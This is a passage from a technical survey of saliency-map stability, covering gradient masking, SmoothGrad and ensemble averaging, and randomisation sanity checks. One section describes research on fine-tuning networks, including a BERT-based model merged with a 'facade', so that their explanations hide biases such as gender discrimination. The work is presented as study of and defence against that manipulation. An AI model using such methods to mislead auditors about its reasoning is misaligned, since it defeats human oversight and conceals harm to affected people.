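A saliency map can be stable and misleading even when the backward pass follows the chain rule exactly, because the network's own gradients may carry little information. This property is called gradient masking, a term from research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed enough for the network to misclassify it, but so slightly that a person hardly notices.

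An attacker can use the gradient to work out which way to change each pixel, so some defenders tried to make the gradient useless. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, called such defences "gradient masking". One example it gives is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The classifier's output stays constant until a different training image becomes the closest, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

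Papernot and colleagues showed that a network can remain vulnerable to adversarial examples even when its gradient is of little use to an attacker. They collected a defended network's labels for a set of inputs, trained a substitute network on them, and used the substitute's gradient to construct adversarial examples. In one test on handwritten digits, the defended network had been trained on adversarial examples with pixel changes of 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks with changes of 0.3 succeeded 10% of the time using the defended network's own gradient and 39% of the time using the substitute's. The defended network was therefore sensitive to changes that its own gradient didn't reveal. After training with changes of 0.3, both rates were about 1%, so this network seems to have become more robust, not just harder to attack through its gradient.

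### Forms and signs of masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, counts a gradient as useless if it is too small, too noisy or points in the wrong direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause this:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or are incorrect, because of a non-differentiable step or numerical errors. (Balduzzi and colleagues used the same word for gradients that become unrelated from one input to the next.)
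- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices made each time the network runs.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, typically after many repeated computations.

Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, seven relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also listed signs that a network's gradients are masked:

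| Observation | Why it suggests masking |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack that takes many small steps | The many-step attack is stronger unless its search gets stuck |
| An attack without gradients beats one that uses them | Access to the gradient should help |
| An attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails | With no limit, an attacker can replace the whole image |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | A useful gradient should lead to them |
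| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate | The attacker has more options |

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that an unlimited attack could turn every pixel grey, which makes classification impossible. A network that still appears accurate under an unlimited attack is probably masking its gradients.

Masking can also arise by accident. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied a training method that clips the gradients used to update the weights and adds noise to them, which limits how much a network reveals about any single training example. In one small network trained with a high clipping limit and a lot of noise, the success rate of a gradient attack stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. A second architecture trained with the same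 settings did not show this plateau, so the effect depends on the network as well as the training method.

In the other networks, the same attack generally reached 100%. So an ordinary network's gradient is informative about small changes to the image, even though retraining alters it considerably. It may not be very informative about large changes, such as removing an object, so a gradient that helps an attacker can be nearly useless for finding out which objects the network relies on.

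### Saturated probabilities

The final layer of a classifier can mask gradients too. With two classes, let $z$ be the difference between their raw scores. The probability of the first class is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. Suppose the network is 99.9% confident and covering an object would lower $z$ by 10. Extrapolating from the slope gives a drop in probability of about 0.01, but the probability actually falls from 0.999 to about 0.04.

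If several networks are all this confident, the standard deviation of their maps is about 250 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$, assuming that the gradients of $z$ vary equally in both cases. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye suggest treating a low standard deviation as a sign of a robust explanation and a high one as a sign of low quality. By that standard the maps would be much better, although the networks agree no more than they did at $p = 0.5$. The coefficient of variation avoids this mistake because it divides the standard deviation by the mean, which shrinks by the same factor.

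However, the coefficient of variation is unchanged only if the networks are equally confident. If one network has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.999, the factors are 0.0099 and 0.0010. Even with identical gradients of $z$, the coefficient of variation would be 0.82 at every pixel with a positive score. The cosine similarity would still be 1, since it ignores each map's overall size. Computing gradients of raw scores, as Woerl and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

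### Flat steps and ripples

Goodfellow's main example puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network. It rounds every pixel value up to the next of $c$ evenly spaced levels:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}.$$

With $c = 255$, the rounding only reduces the image to 8-bit precision, so predictions hardly change. But the gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a pixel usually still rounds to the same value after a tiny change. Every retrained network then has the same blank map, so the standard deviation is zero and the coefficient of variation is undefined.

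Masking can also produce a stable map that isn't blank. Goodfellow describes a continuous version of the staircase, in which a short ramp joins each step to the next. If each ramp takes up a fifth of a step's width and pixel values are spread evenly, about 80% of pixels lie on flat parts and have a gradient of zero in every network. If two networks' original gradients are unrelated Gaussian noise, the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the absolute values of their scores is 0 without the staircase and about 0.58 with it. The maps agree because they have zeros in the same places. The pixel values alone determine those places, so they carry no information about either classifier.

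Other kinds of masking make maps less stable. Suppose each retrained network computes the earlier function $x + 0.1\sin(20\pi x)$ with its ripple shifted by a random amount. Across networks, the slope at a given point then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4.4, even though moving $x$ by 1 changes every network's output by exactly 1. Stochastic gradients also make maps less stable, because they differ from one pass through the network to the next.

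Masking therefore has no single effect on explanation variance. Masked gradients agree across retrained networks only if they are determined by something the networks have in common, such as the staircase or a shared training target.

### Networks trained to give a chosen explanation

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that discriminates against women. Its classifier scores applicants by $0.9 \cdot \text{gender} + 0.1 \cdot \text{income}$, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, so the gradient (0.9, 0.1) exposes the bias. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. Taxes are always 40% of income, which means that

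$$1000 \cdot (0.4 \cdot \text{income} - \text{taxes}) = 0$$

for every applicant. Adding this expression to the score changes no decision, but the gradient becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender now looks irrelevant. The new gradient is mathematically correct. It describes what would happen if taxes changed while income stayed the same, which never happens in the data.

The same trick works whenever the data occupy only some of the directions in the input space. Anders and colleagues proved that if the data lie on a $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space, another classifier exists that has identical outputs on that surface but almost any chosen gradient. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between its gradient and the chosen one is at most $d/D$. For MNIST's 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they approximated the surface around each image with 30 dimensions, which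 gives a bound of about 0.04.

To build such classifiers, they fine-tuned trained networks with a two-part loss. One part keeps the outputs close to those of the original network, and the other pulls the saliency map towards a target picture, in this case the number 42. The resulting maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, including on test images. Anders and colleagues report that accuracy changed by about 0.2%, but for the plain gradient on CIFAR-10 it fell from 92.5% to 91.8%, which is still a small drop.

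Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had earlier fine-tuned three large ImageNet classifiers in a similar way. One aim was to make the saliency map highlight the border of the image, whatever the image showed. With GradCAM, this succeeded by their criterion on 82 to 97% of validation images, depending on the network. With layer-wise relevance propagation, it succeeded on 88% for VGG19 and 83% for ResNet50, but only 27% for DenseNet121. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points across these networks. Only the GradCAM results are examples of gradient masking, because GradCAM uses true gradients at an internal layer, whereas relevance propagation has its own backward rules.

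Heo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had changed what the network relies on, which could make the new maps correct. They used a DenseNet121 they had trained to hide the pixels its GradCAM maps originally ranked highest, altered pixels in each map's order of importance, and measured how far the class score fell. The original network's maps worked equally well for both networks, which suggests that the manipulated network still relied on much the same pixels. The manipulated network's own maps did worse than a random order.

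Language models are vulnerable as well. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, trained a small "facade" network whose output is nearly constant but whose gradient is large at a chosen place, such as the first token (a word or part of a word). They then merged it with a model based on BERT, a widely used language model, by adding the two outputs. The merged model made the same predictions as the original 99% of the time on a sentiment task and 98% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Its explanations were very different:

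| How often the first token ranks highest | Original model | Merged model | Merged model, original's gradients also reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, gradient × input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Sentiment, SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Sentiment, Integrated Gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |
| Sentence inference, gradient × input | 0.6% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| Sentence inference, Integrated Gradients | 0.3% | 2.5% | 5.6% |
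| Question answering, gradient × input | 0.5% | 49.0% | not tested |

In another test, Wang and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on gender-imbalanced data to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians'. Pronouns such as "he" and "her" originally received 15% more importance than the average token. Once the classifier was merged with a facade that draws attention to common function words, they received 56% less. The facade was reused from the sentiment task, so hiding a bias doesn't require a new facade for every model.

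Integrated Gradients resisted the merging because its scores sum to the difference between two outputs. The facade's output is nearly the same everywhere, so the facade's contributions must nearly cancel. This protection is limited. Reducing the original model's gradients raised the sentiment figure to 48%, and Anders and colleagues manipulated Integrated Gradients directly by including it in the training loss.

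If an engineer fine-tuned every member of an ensemble towards the same target, the members would all have similar saliency maps, and the low variance would not be evidence of how they classify images. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro hope that users will one day receive a prediction and an explanation, each with its uncertainty, as the "complete set of information required for trustworthiness", but the manipulated ensemble could provide all of this and still mislead them.

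These experiments show that deliberate optimisation can produce masking, but they don't measure how often it occurs by chance. Ordinary training has no target picture, and the random components it leaves in the gradient tend to make the maps of retrained networks differ. When Anders and colleagues removed the gradient components in directions in which the data don't vary, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike again and had less visible noise. But this requires estimating the directions in which the data do vary, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10.

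### Separating the network from the backward rule

The guided rule leaves the network and its plain gradient unchanged, so it is not gradient masking. It also does not repair masked gradients. If a staircase function precedes the network, the guided signal is still multiplied by that function's zero slope before it reaches the pixels.

A modified backward pass can sometimes be more informative than the true gradient. Athalye and colleagues attacked some defences that process the image with a non-differentiable function that returns nearly the same image. They ran this function normally on the forward pass and treated it as the identity on the backward pass. The result wasn't the network's true gradient, but following it changed the predictions, which showed that it was useful. Any modified rule needs a check of this kind before anyone relies on it.

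An experiment could settle whether the stability of guided maps comes from the network or from the guided backpropagation rule. A researcher would compute a plain gradient and a guided map of the same raw class score for every member of one deep ensemble. The researcher could then measure each method's stability across the members with the signal-to-noise ratio or the average cosine similarity, as long as signs are treated the same way for both methods.

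| Plain gradients across the ensemble | Guided maps across the ensemble | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Vary little | Vary little | The network is the likely source of the stability |
| Vary a lot | Vary little | The guided rule is the source |
| Vary a lot | Vary a lot | Guided maps are not stable for this network |
| Vary little | Vary a lot | The guided rule adds variation |

Low variance in both wouldn't prove that the gradients are masked, because the networks' gradients might be similar and still informative. To find out, the researcher would change the images, compare the actual change in each score with the change that the gradient predicts, and look for the signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues list. The guided rule alone might also have made the maps stable. The researcher could test this by repeating the experiment with networks whose plain gradients vary more.

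Existing measurements mostly suggest that the guided rule makes the maps agree. Plain gradients varied a lot in the ordinary image classifiers that Woerl and colleagues tested. In the untrained one-layer networks analysed earlier, guided maps agreed closely even though the plain gradients were unrelated. The rule must cause the agreement in those networks, since they have learned nothing that could produce it.

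Eitel and Ritter's brain-scan experiment on trained networks comes close to the proposed comparison. It used the same networks for each method and a measure that doesn't depend on scale. After correction for region size, Guided Backpropagation was about 12 percentage points more repeatable than gradient × input. The plain gradient might have scored even lower, because every network receives the same scan and multiplying by it probably makes the maps more alike. But the gap is modest, and averaging over whole regions hides much of the pixel-level noise. For the small classifiers that Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro used, the cause can't be determined without measuring their plain gradients.

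## Lowering variance by averaging and smoothing

Guided Backpropagation lowers the variance of saliency maps by discarding part of the backward signal. Averaging and smoothing can lower the variance without discarding any of the signal, and the result is often still an exact gradient, though usually of a different function. Users therefore need to know which function a smoothed map explains.

### Averaging over noisy copies of an image

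SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the method, suggests that the visual noise in gradient maps may come from "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives". The paper tracks a derivative along a short line from a photograph to a slightly noisier copy. The derivative fluctuates sharply, even though a person can't tell the two images apart and the network classifies every image on the line correctly.

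Zifan Wang, Haofan Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, proved that with Gaussian noise $z$ and unlimited samples,

$$\mathbb{E}_z[\nabla f(x+z)] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_z[f(x+z)].$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a blurred network, whose output for an image is the original network's average output over noisy copies of that image. SmoothGrad therefore explains the blurred network exactly if it averages signed gradients. The equation no longer holds if it averages absolute values, because positive and negative gradients then can't cancel.

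The earlier functions $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x + 0.1\sin(20\pi x)$ show the effect of blurring. Their slopes at $x = 0$ are:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Slope of blurred $f$ | Slope of blurred $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1 | 7.28 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 6.16 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 3.85 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |

With enough noise, the two slopes nearly agree. The slope of 1.05 correctly predicts that raising $x$ by 1 raises $g$ by about 1, but for a change of 0.001 it predicts a rise of about 0.001, when $g$ actually rises by 0.007.

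Blurring doesn't help when networks differ on a larger scale. If one network computes $y = x_1$ and another computes $y = x_2$, their SmoothGrad maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every noise level.

### The variance that remains

With $n$ noisy copies, the random error of the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many copies. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) derived a bound with the same dependence on $n$ and found that far fewer copies were enough in practice.

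More copies remove only the sampling error. Let $S$ be the score that SmoothGrad would give a pixel with unlimited copies, and $\tau^2$ the variance of that pixel's gradient across noisy copies within one network. Across retrained networks, the variance of the SmoothGrad score is

$$\text{Var}(S) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\tau^2]}{n}.$$

If the variance between networks is 1 and the average variance within a network is 4, the total is 1.4 with ten copies and 1.04 with a hundred. It can't fall below 1 unless the noise level changes, and changing the noise level also changes the function that the map explains.

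Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two networks on separate parts of ImageNet. SmoothGrad made the two networks' maps more alike but less like the plain gradients. The researchers found a similar trade-off on several image datasets. Smoothing also made maps more stable when the training algorithm or architecture changed. They recommend prioritizing stability when studying the data and closeness to the plain gradient when debugging a network.

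In Woerl and colleagues' small test, adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients raised the signal-to-noise ratio for all three architectures on CIFAR-10 but lowered it for all three on Imagenette. Integrated Gradients already averages along a path, which may leave less for SmoothGrad to improve.

Ye and Farnia also bound the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient by a quantity proportional to the noise level. Such a bound can't hold for ReLU units. The slope of a ReLU just above zero is 1, but its average over noisy copies of the input is about ½, however small the noise. A little noise can therefore change the map considerably if the image is close to a boundary between linear regions.

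*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) argues that SmoothGrad adds higher-order derivatives to the gradient rather than smoothing it. For a function with a valid Taylor series, both descriptions are correct, because the gradient plus these added terms is the Taylor expansion of the smoothed gradient. The series fails for ReLU networks, whose higher derivatives are zero inside each linear region. For a single ReLU at $x = 0.5$, with noise of standard deviation 1, the series gives a slope of 1. The true average is 0.69, because 31% of the noisy copies fall below zero, where the slope is 0.

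### Masked gradients and the choice of samples

Averaging can recover some information from a masked gradient. The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a gradient of zero at $x = 2$, but SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 1 gives 0.16 because some noisy copies of the input land on the sloping part. For the staircase function, SmoothGrad returns 0 because the gradient is zero at almost every noisy copy, even though the blurred staircase has a slope of about 1. The two values differ because the equation above doesn't hold for functions with jumps.

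A method that uses outputs instead of gradients would find that slope. Agarwal and colleagues showed that SmoothGrad and a simplified version of LIME converge to the same map, in which the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\text{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

for noisy copies $a$ of the image. They state the result for any function, but the staircase is an exception. There the covariance formula, which describes the LIME variant, gives about 1, while the averaged gradients give 0.

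SmoothGrad also keeps some weaknesses of the method it averages. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) considers a shift of the input that the first layer's biases compensate for, so the network's predictions stay the same. Gradient × input gives different maps before and after the shift, and so does SmoothGrad applied to gradient × input.

The noisy copies may not be valid images either, because the noise gives a black pixel a value below black in about half of them. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that such values cause up to 12.6% of the grain that remains after smoothing.

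Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, argue that the samples should resemble natural images. They set random pixels to zero instead of adding noise, and average the absolute gradients. In a separate test, they fine-tuned a ResNet50 on images with added noise and altered brightness. Maps from some gradient-averaging methods then got worse, which they attribute to the network having learned to ignore the noise.

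They evaluate a map by its "explanation certainty", the probability of the image given the map, and estimate a lower bound on it from the mutual information between the two. Their method scored higher on this measure than the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on every ImageNet model they tested. But a copy of the image would have the highest possible mutual information even though it contains no information about the network.

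Their theoretical argument has a related problem. They conclude that the best samples follow the distribution of natural images, but if every photograph used samples from that one distribution, all photographs of a class would have the same map and the mutual information would be zero. Dropping pixels avoids this because the samples still come from the photograph, but then the theorem doesn't justify the method.

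### Averaging over an ensemble

The average of several networks' gradients is the exact gradient of their mean output:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla f_t(x) = \nabla\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)\right).$$

Averaging the gradients of several models' outputs explains an ensemble that averages those outputs. If the ensemble averages probabilities, a researcher has to average the gradients of the probabilities, not of the raw scores.

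The average gradient of an ensemble may not explain any single network in it. Suppose the second of two pixels is black (0) in every training image. One network computes $y = x_1 + 2x_2$ and another computes $y = x_1 - 2x_2$, so they agree on every training image. Their gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2), which average to (1, 0). The ensemble's mean output is $x_1$, so the average gradient correctly gives the second pixel no importance for the ensemble. But raising that pixel by 0.1 raises the first network's output by 0.2 and lowers the second's by the same amount.

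The same happens, to a lesser degree, in real classifiers. At the signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59 that Woerl and colleagues measured for ResNet18, the average maps of two separate 30-network ensembles would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91, assuming independent deviations. Either average would have a similarity of only about 0.5 to the gradient of a single network, so it would be a stable explanation of the ensemble but would poorly explain any network deployed alone.

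Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro show the spread next to the average, which makes the disagreement visible. In the two-pixel example, the standard deviations are 0 and 2, so a user could tell that the second pixel's average of zero doesn't mean every network ignores it.

NoiseGrad avoids retraining by adding noise to the weights of one network. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups it with SmoothGrad and with FusionGrad, which combines NoiseGrad and SmoothGrad. NoiseGrad explains the mean output of networks whose weights are close to the trained ones, and it leaves out networks trained from other random initializations.

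### Smoother units and curvature

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely noticeable changes to photographs so that each one's saliency map resembled that of another image. They tested six saliency methods on VGG-16, including the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, with 100 images for each method. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001.

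They explain this vulnerability geometrically. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way. ReLU units put kinks in the surface, so the researchers replaced them with softplus units:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z}).$$

A large $\beta$ closely approximates ReLU, and a small one rounds off its kink. They proved that the gradients at two points on the surface, once scaled to unit length, differ by at most $\beta C$ times the distance between the points along the surface, where $C$ depends on the weights.

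The replacement applies only to the explanation, and the original network still makes the prediction. A $\beta$ of about 1 worked well. Lowering $\beta$ restored the original maps for manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the softened network were less successful. SmoothGrad resisted manipulation about as well but typically needed 10 to 50 passes instead of one.

For a single ReLU unit, replacing ReLU with softplus is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a slightly different noise distribution. In a deeper network, softplus smooths each unit separately, so the map explains a network with the same weights but different units. In the three-unit network at (2, 1), setting $\beta = 1$ changes the output from 3 to 2.47 and the gradient from (−1, 5) to (−0.56, 4.37). As $\beta$ approaches zero, each unit's slope approaches ½ for any input and the gradient approaches (−1, 3) everywhere, so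 in the limit no change to the input would alter the map.

Zifan Wang and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for SmoothGrad on networks of any depth. If the output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, two images' SmoothGrad maps differ by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ times the distance between the images. They attacked the maps of 500 CIFAR-10 images, 500 images from a flower dataset, and 1,000 ImageNet images. SmoothGrad and a variant with uniform noise resisted the attacks better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on most measures, especially on ImageNet. They left out Guided Backpropagation because it may not be sensitive to the model.

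These results concern how explanations change with the input, not explanation variance. For example, the networks $y = x_1$ and $y = x_2$ both have constant gradients, but their saliency maps highlight entirely different features.

### Filtering out fine detail

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) introduced FORGrad, which removes the finest spatial patterns from the gradient by applying a Fourier transform and deleting everything above a cut-off frequency. For each network and method, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest faithfulness score (the insertion score minus the deletion score) on 1,280 ImageNet images. They then tested that cut-off on 1,280 other images.

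| ResNet50 | Faithfulness score, original | With FORGrad | Change of map under input noise, original | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The faithfulness scores rose, as expected, because the cut-off was chosen to maximise them. The correlation between the scores of randomly chosen pixels and the effect of removing them barely changed (from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient). Muzellec and colleagues consider this measure biased towards fine detail. They didn't test whether filtering makes the maps of retrained networks more alike.

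A filtered plain gradient is exact only for broad changes to the image, such as brightening neighbouring pixels together. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have gradients (3, −1, 3, −1), and the filter replaces each with their average, giving (1, 1, 1, 1). Brightening all four by 0.1 raises the score by 0.4 according to either map. Brightening the first and third by 0.1 while darkening the others by the same amount raises the score by 0.8, but the filtered map predicts no change.

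### Training networks with cleaner gradients

Another way to lower variance is to change the network itself, so that the saliency map explains that network and not a smoothed substitute. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) compute the gradient for each training image and assign random values to the pixels with the lowest gradients. The training loss then penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the original and altered images, which teaches the network to ignore those pixels.

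On MNIST, removing the highest-scoring pixels lowered accuracy faster after this training than after ordinary training, for every gradient-based method tested. The maps may have become more accurate, or the new network may depend on fewer pixels, so removing them does more damage. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it uses two different networks. On CIFAR-10, the reported times imply that this training took about 155 minutes, compared with 47 for ordinary training.

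Zifan Wang and colleagues instead penalise the curvature of the training loss, which made maps more resistant to attack on nearly all measures. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines training on adversarial examples with smoothing inside the network, and also defines stability in terms of small input changes. In each case, the plain gradient correctly describes the newly trained network but can't explain the predictions of a classifier already in use.

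### Noise, or detail that the network used

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that graininess in a gradient map reflects sharp changes in the network's function. They trained otherwise identical networks with ReLU units smoothed to different degrees, using ten random seeds per dataset. On average, networks with smoother units had less fine detail in their plain gradients. Smoothing a ReLU network's explanation without smoothing its units would therefore hide a real property of the network.

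They measure the loss as an "explanation gap", the difference in average spatial frequency between the original map and the smoothed one. The gap reflects missing detail but not misplaced importance. If a whole map were shifted sideways, with the edges wrapping round, every bright region would be in the wrong place, but the gap would be zero because the map's spatial frequencies would not change.

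Muzellec and colleagues consider the fine detail uninformative. They traced much of it to max-pooling and found a similar pattern in an untrained ResNet50. In trained networks, removing the detail hardly affected how well the gradient predicted the output after the small changes they tested. The two positions are compatible if the detail is a real part of the gradient but comes largely from the architecture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad to remove the noise but still considers it uncertain whether the noise reflects learned features.

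Whether to remove the detail depends on which changes to the image the map should explain. If a classifier recognises a disease from tiny bright spots in a scan, a strong filter could erase the evidence it used. If the question is about whole organs, the same filter might remove only distractions. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting which perturbations define an input's neighbourhood, and for SmoothGrad these include the noise level. A researcher can then change the image by a similar amount and check whether the smoothed map predicts how the original network responds.

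## Does the explanation change when the network is randomised?

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. Adebayo and colleagues based their randomisation tests on this idea. The tests matter for explanation variance because a map that stays the same when the weights are randomised will probably also stay the same when the network is retrained, so its stability is no evidence that it is right.

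### Three ways to randomise

In the first test, the researchers gave the output layer random weights and recomputed the map, then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In the second, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else. In the third, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "coat", and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images.

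The weight tests used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier randomised in 17 blocks, and two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The shuffled-label test used only the small networks.

They compared maps using four measures: the rank correlation of the pixel scores, the rank correlation of their absolute values, structural similarity, and the correlation between local edge directions. As a check, they compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs, and all four measures were close to zero.

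| Method | Weights randomised from the output down | Network trained on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| SmoothGrad | Changes into something like a noisy edge picture | Changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Changes | Highlighted area breaks up |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |
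| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |

The description of SmoothGrad under random weights comes from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which counts it as a pass.

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the signs of the scores are kept. On Inception v3, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the correlation of the absolute values stayed high. Adebayo and colleagues traced the high correlation to the multiplication by the input, which gives a black pixel a score of zero whatever its gradient is. The absolute values of two unrelated maps are then correlated because their zeros are in the same places, as with the staircase function earlier. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites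 a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly, which likewise found that Integrated Gradients passes once the signs are kept.

Guided Backpropagation failed most clearly. Adebayo and colleagues reported that its maps did not change under cumulative randomisation in any of their networks. They also found that, for one bone X-ray, the guided map of an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network. This is expected, given both the rule's tendency to copy the image and the convergence of its backward signals.

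Deciding which methods pass takes some judgement, because the researchers set no threshold for how much a map has to change. They list GradCAM as passing, although on Inception v3 the structural similarity of its maps to the originals stayed about as high as for Guided Backpropagation.

The shuffled-label test also lacks a control. It compares two separately trained networks, and Woerl and colleagues found that plain gradients differ greatly between such networks even when both learn the correct labels. A large change after training on shuffled labels could therefore come mostly from retraining. Comparing two networks trained on the correct labels would show how much of the change is due to the labels.

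### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map may justifiably stay the same when the network is randomised. An MNIST image contains only a digit on an empty background, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network also responds mostly to the digit, so the two maps can look alike even if the saliency method is sensitive to the weights. A similar effect is possible on ImageNet, where most photographs show one centred object.

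In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between the trained and random networks' maps over several tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \left(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\right) \Pr(t \mid x).$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map of image $x$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The last factor is the probability that an image like $x$ belongs to task $t$.

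They then designed tasks for which they knew which part of the image mattered:

- In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy.
- In the third, they placed two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet18 to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy.

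In the published examples, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both changed between the random and trained networks. For the espresso and baboon, the maps of the random network and of the ResNet18 before fine-tuning highlighted both pictures. After fine-tuning, the ResNet18's maps highlighted only the espresso.

So guided maps can depend on what a network has learned. But the evidence is limited to example maps, with no similarity score over a test set, and it covers random weights but not shuffled labels. It also includes comparisons between networks trained for different purposes, whose early layers can differ. It doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation can distinguish two classes within one network, which Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues found it does poorly.

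The averaged criterion is also easy to meet, because one task on which the maps differ is usually enough to make $\Lambda$ non-zero. A guided map for an ordinary classifier could still depend very little on the classifier's weights. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method must respond to the model, and conclude that the tests may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

Other researchers have found that the outcome varies with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them, and singled out EfficientDet-D0 as a detector whose explanations pass.

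### What survives above trained lower layers

Binder and colleagues questioned the practice of starting randomisation at the output. As long as the lower layers keep their trained weights, they detect the same features as before. If they don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't respond to it either, so a faithful map gives the grass a low score before and after randomisation. The researchers kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest. Across five random draws, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still highlighted faces, hats and a golf ball, and still gave low scores to the grass and the surface of a lake.

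Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a unit receives equal numbers of large and small activations, the large ones five times the size of the small ones, and its weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, when the large group's total contribution is positive, the small group's contribution exceeds it only about 6% of the time. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the map, even when the weights above that layer are random.

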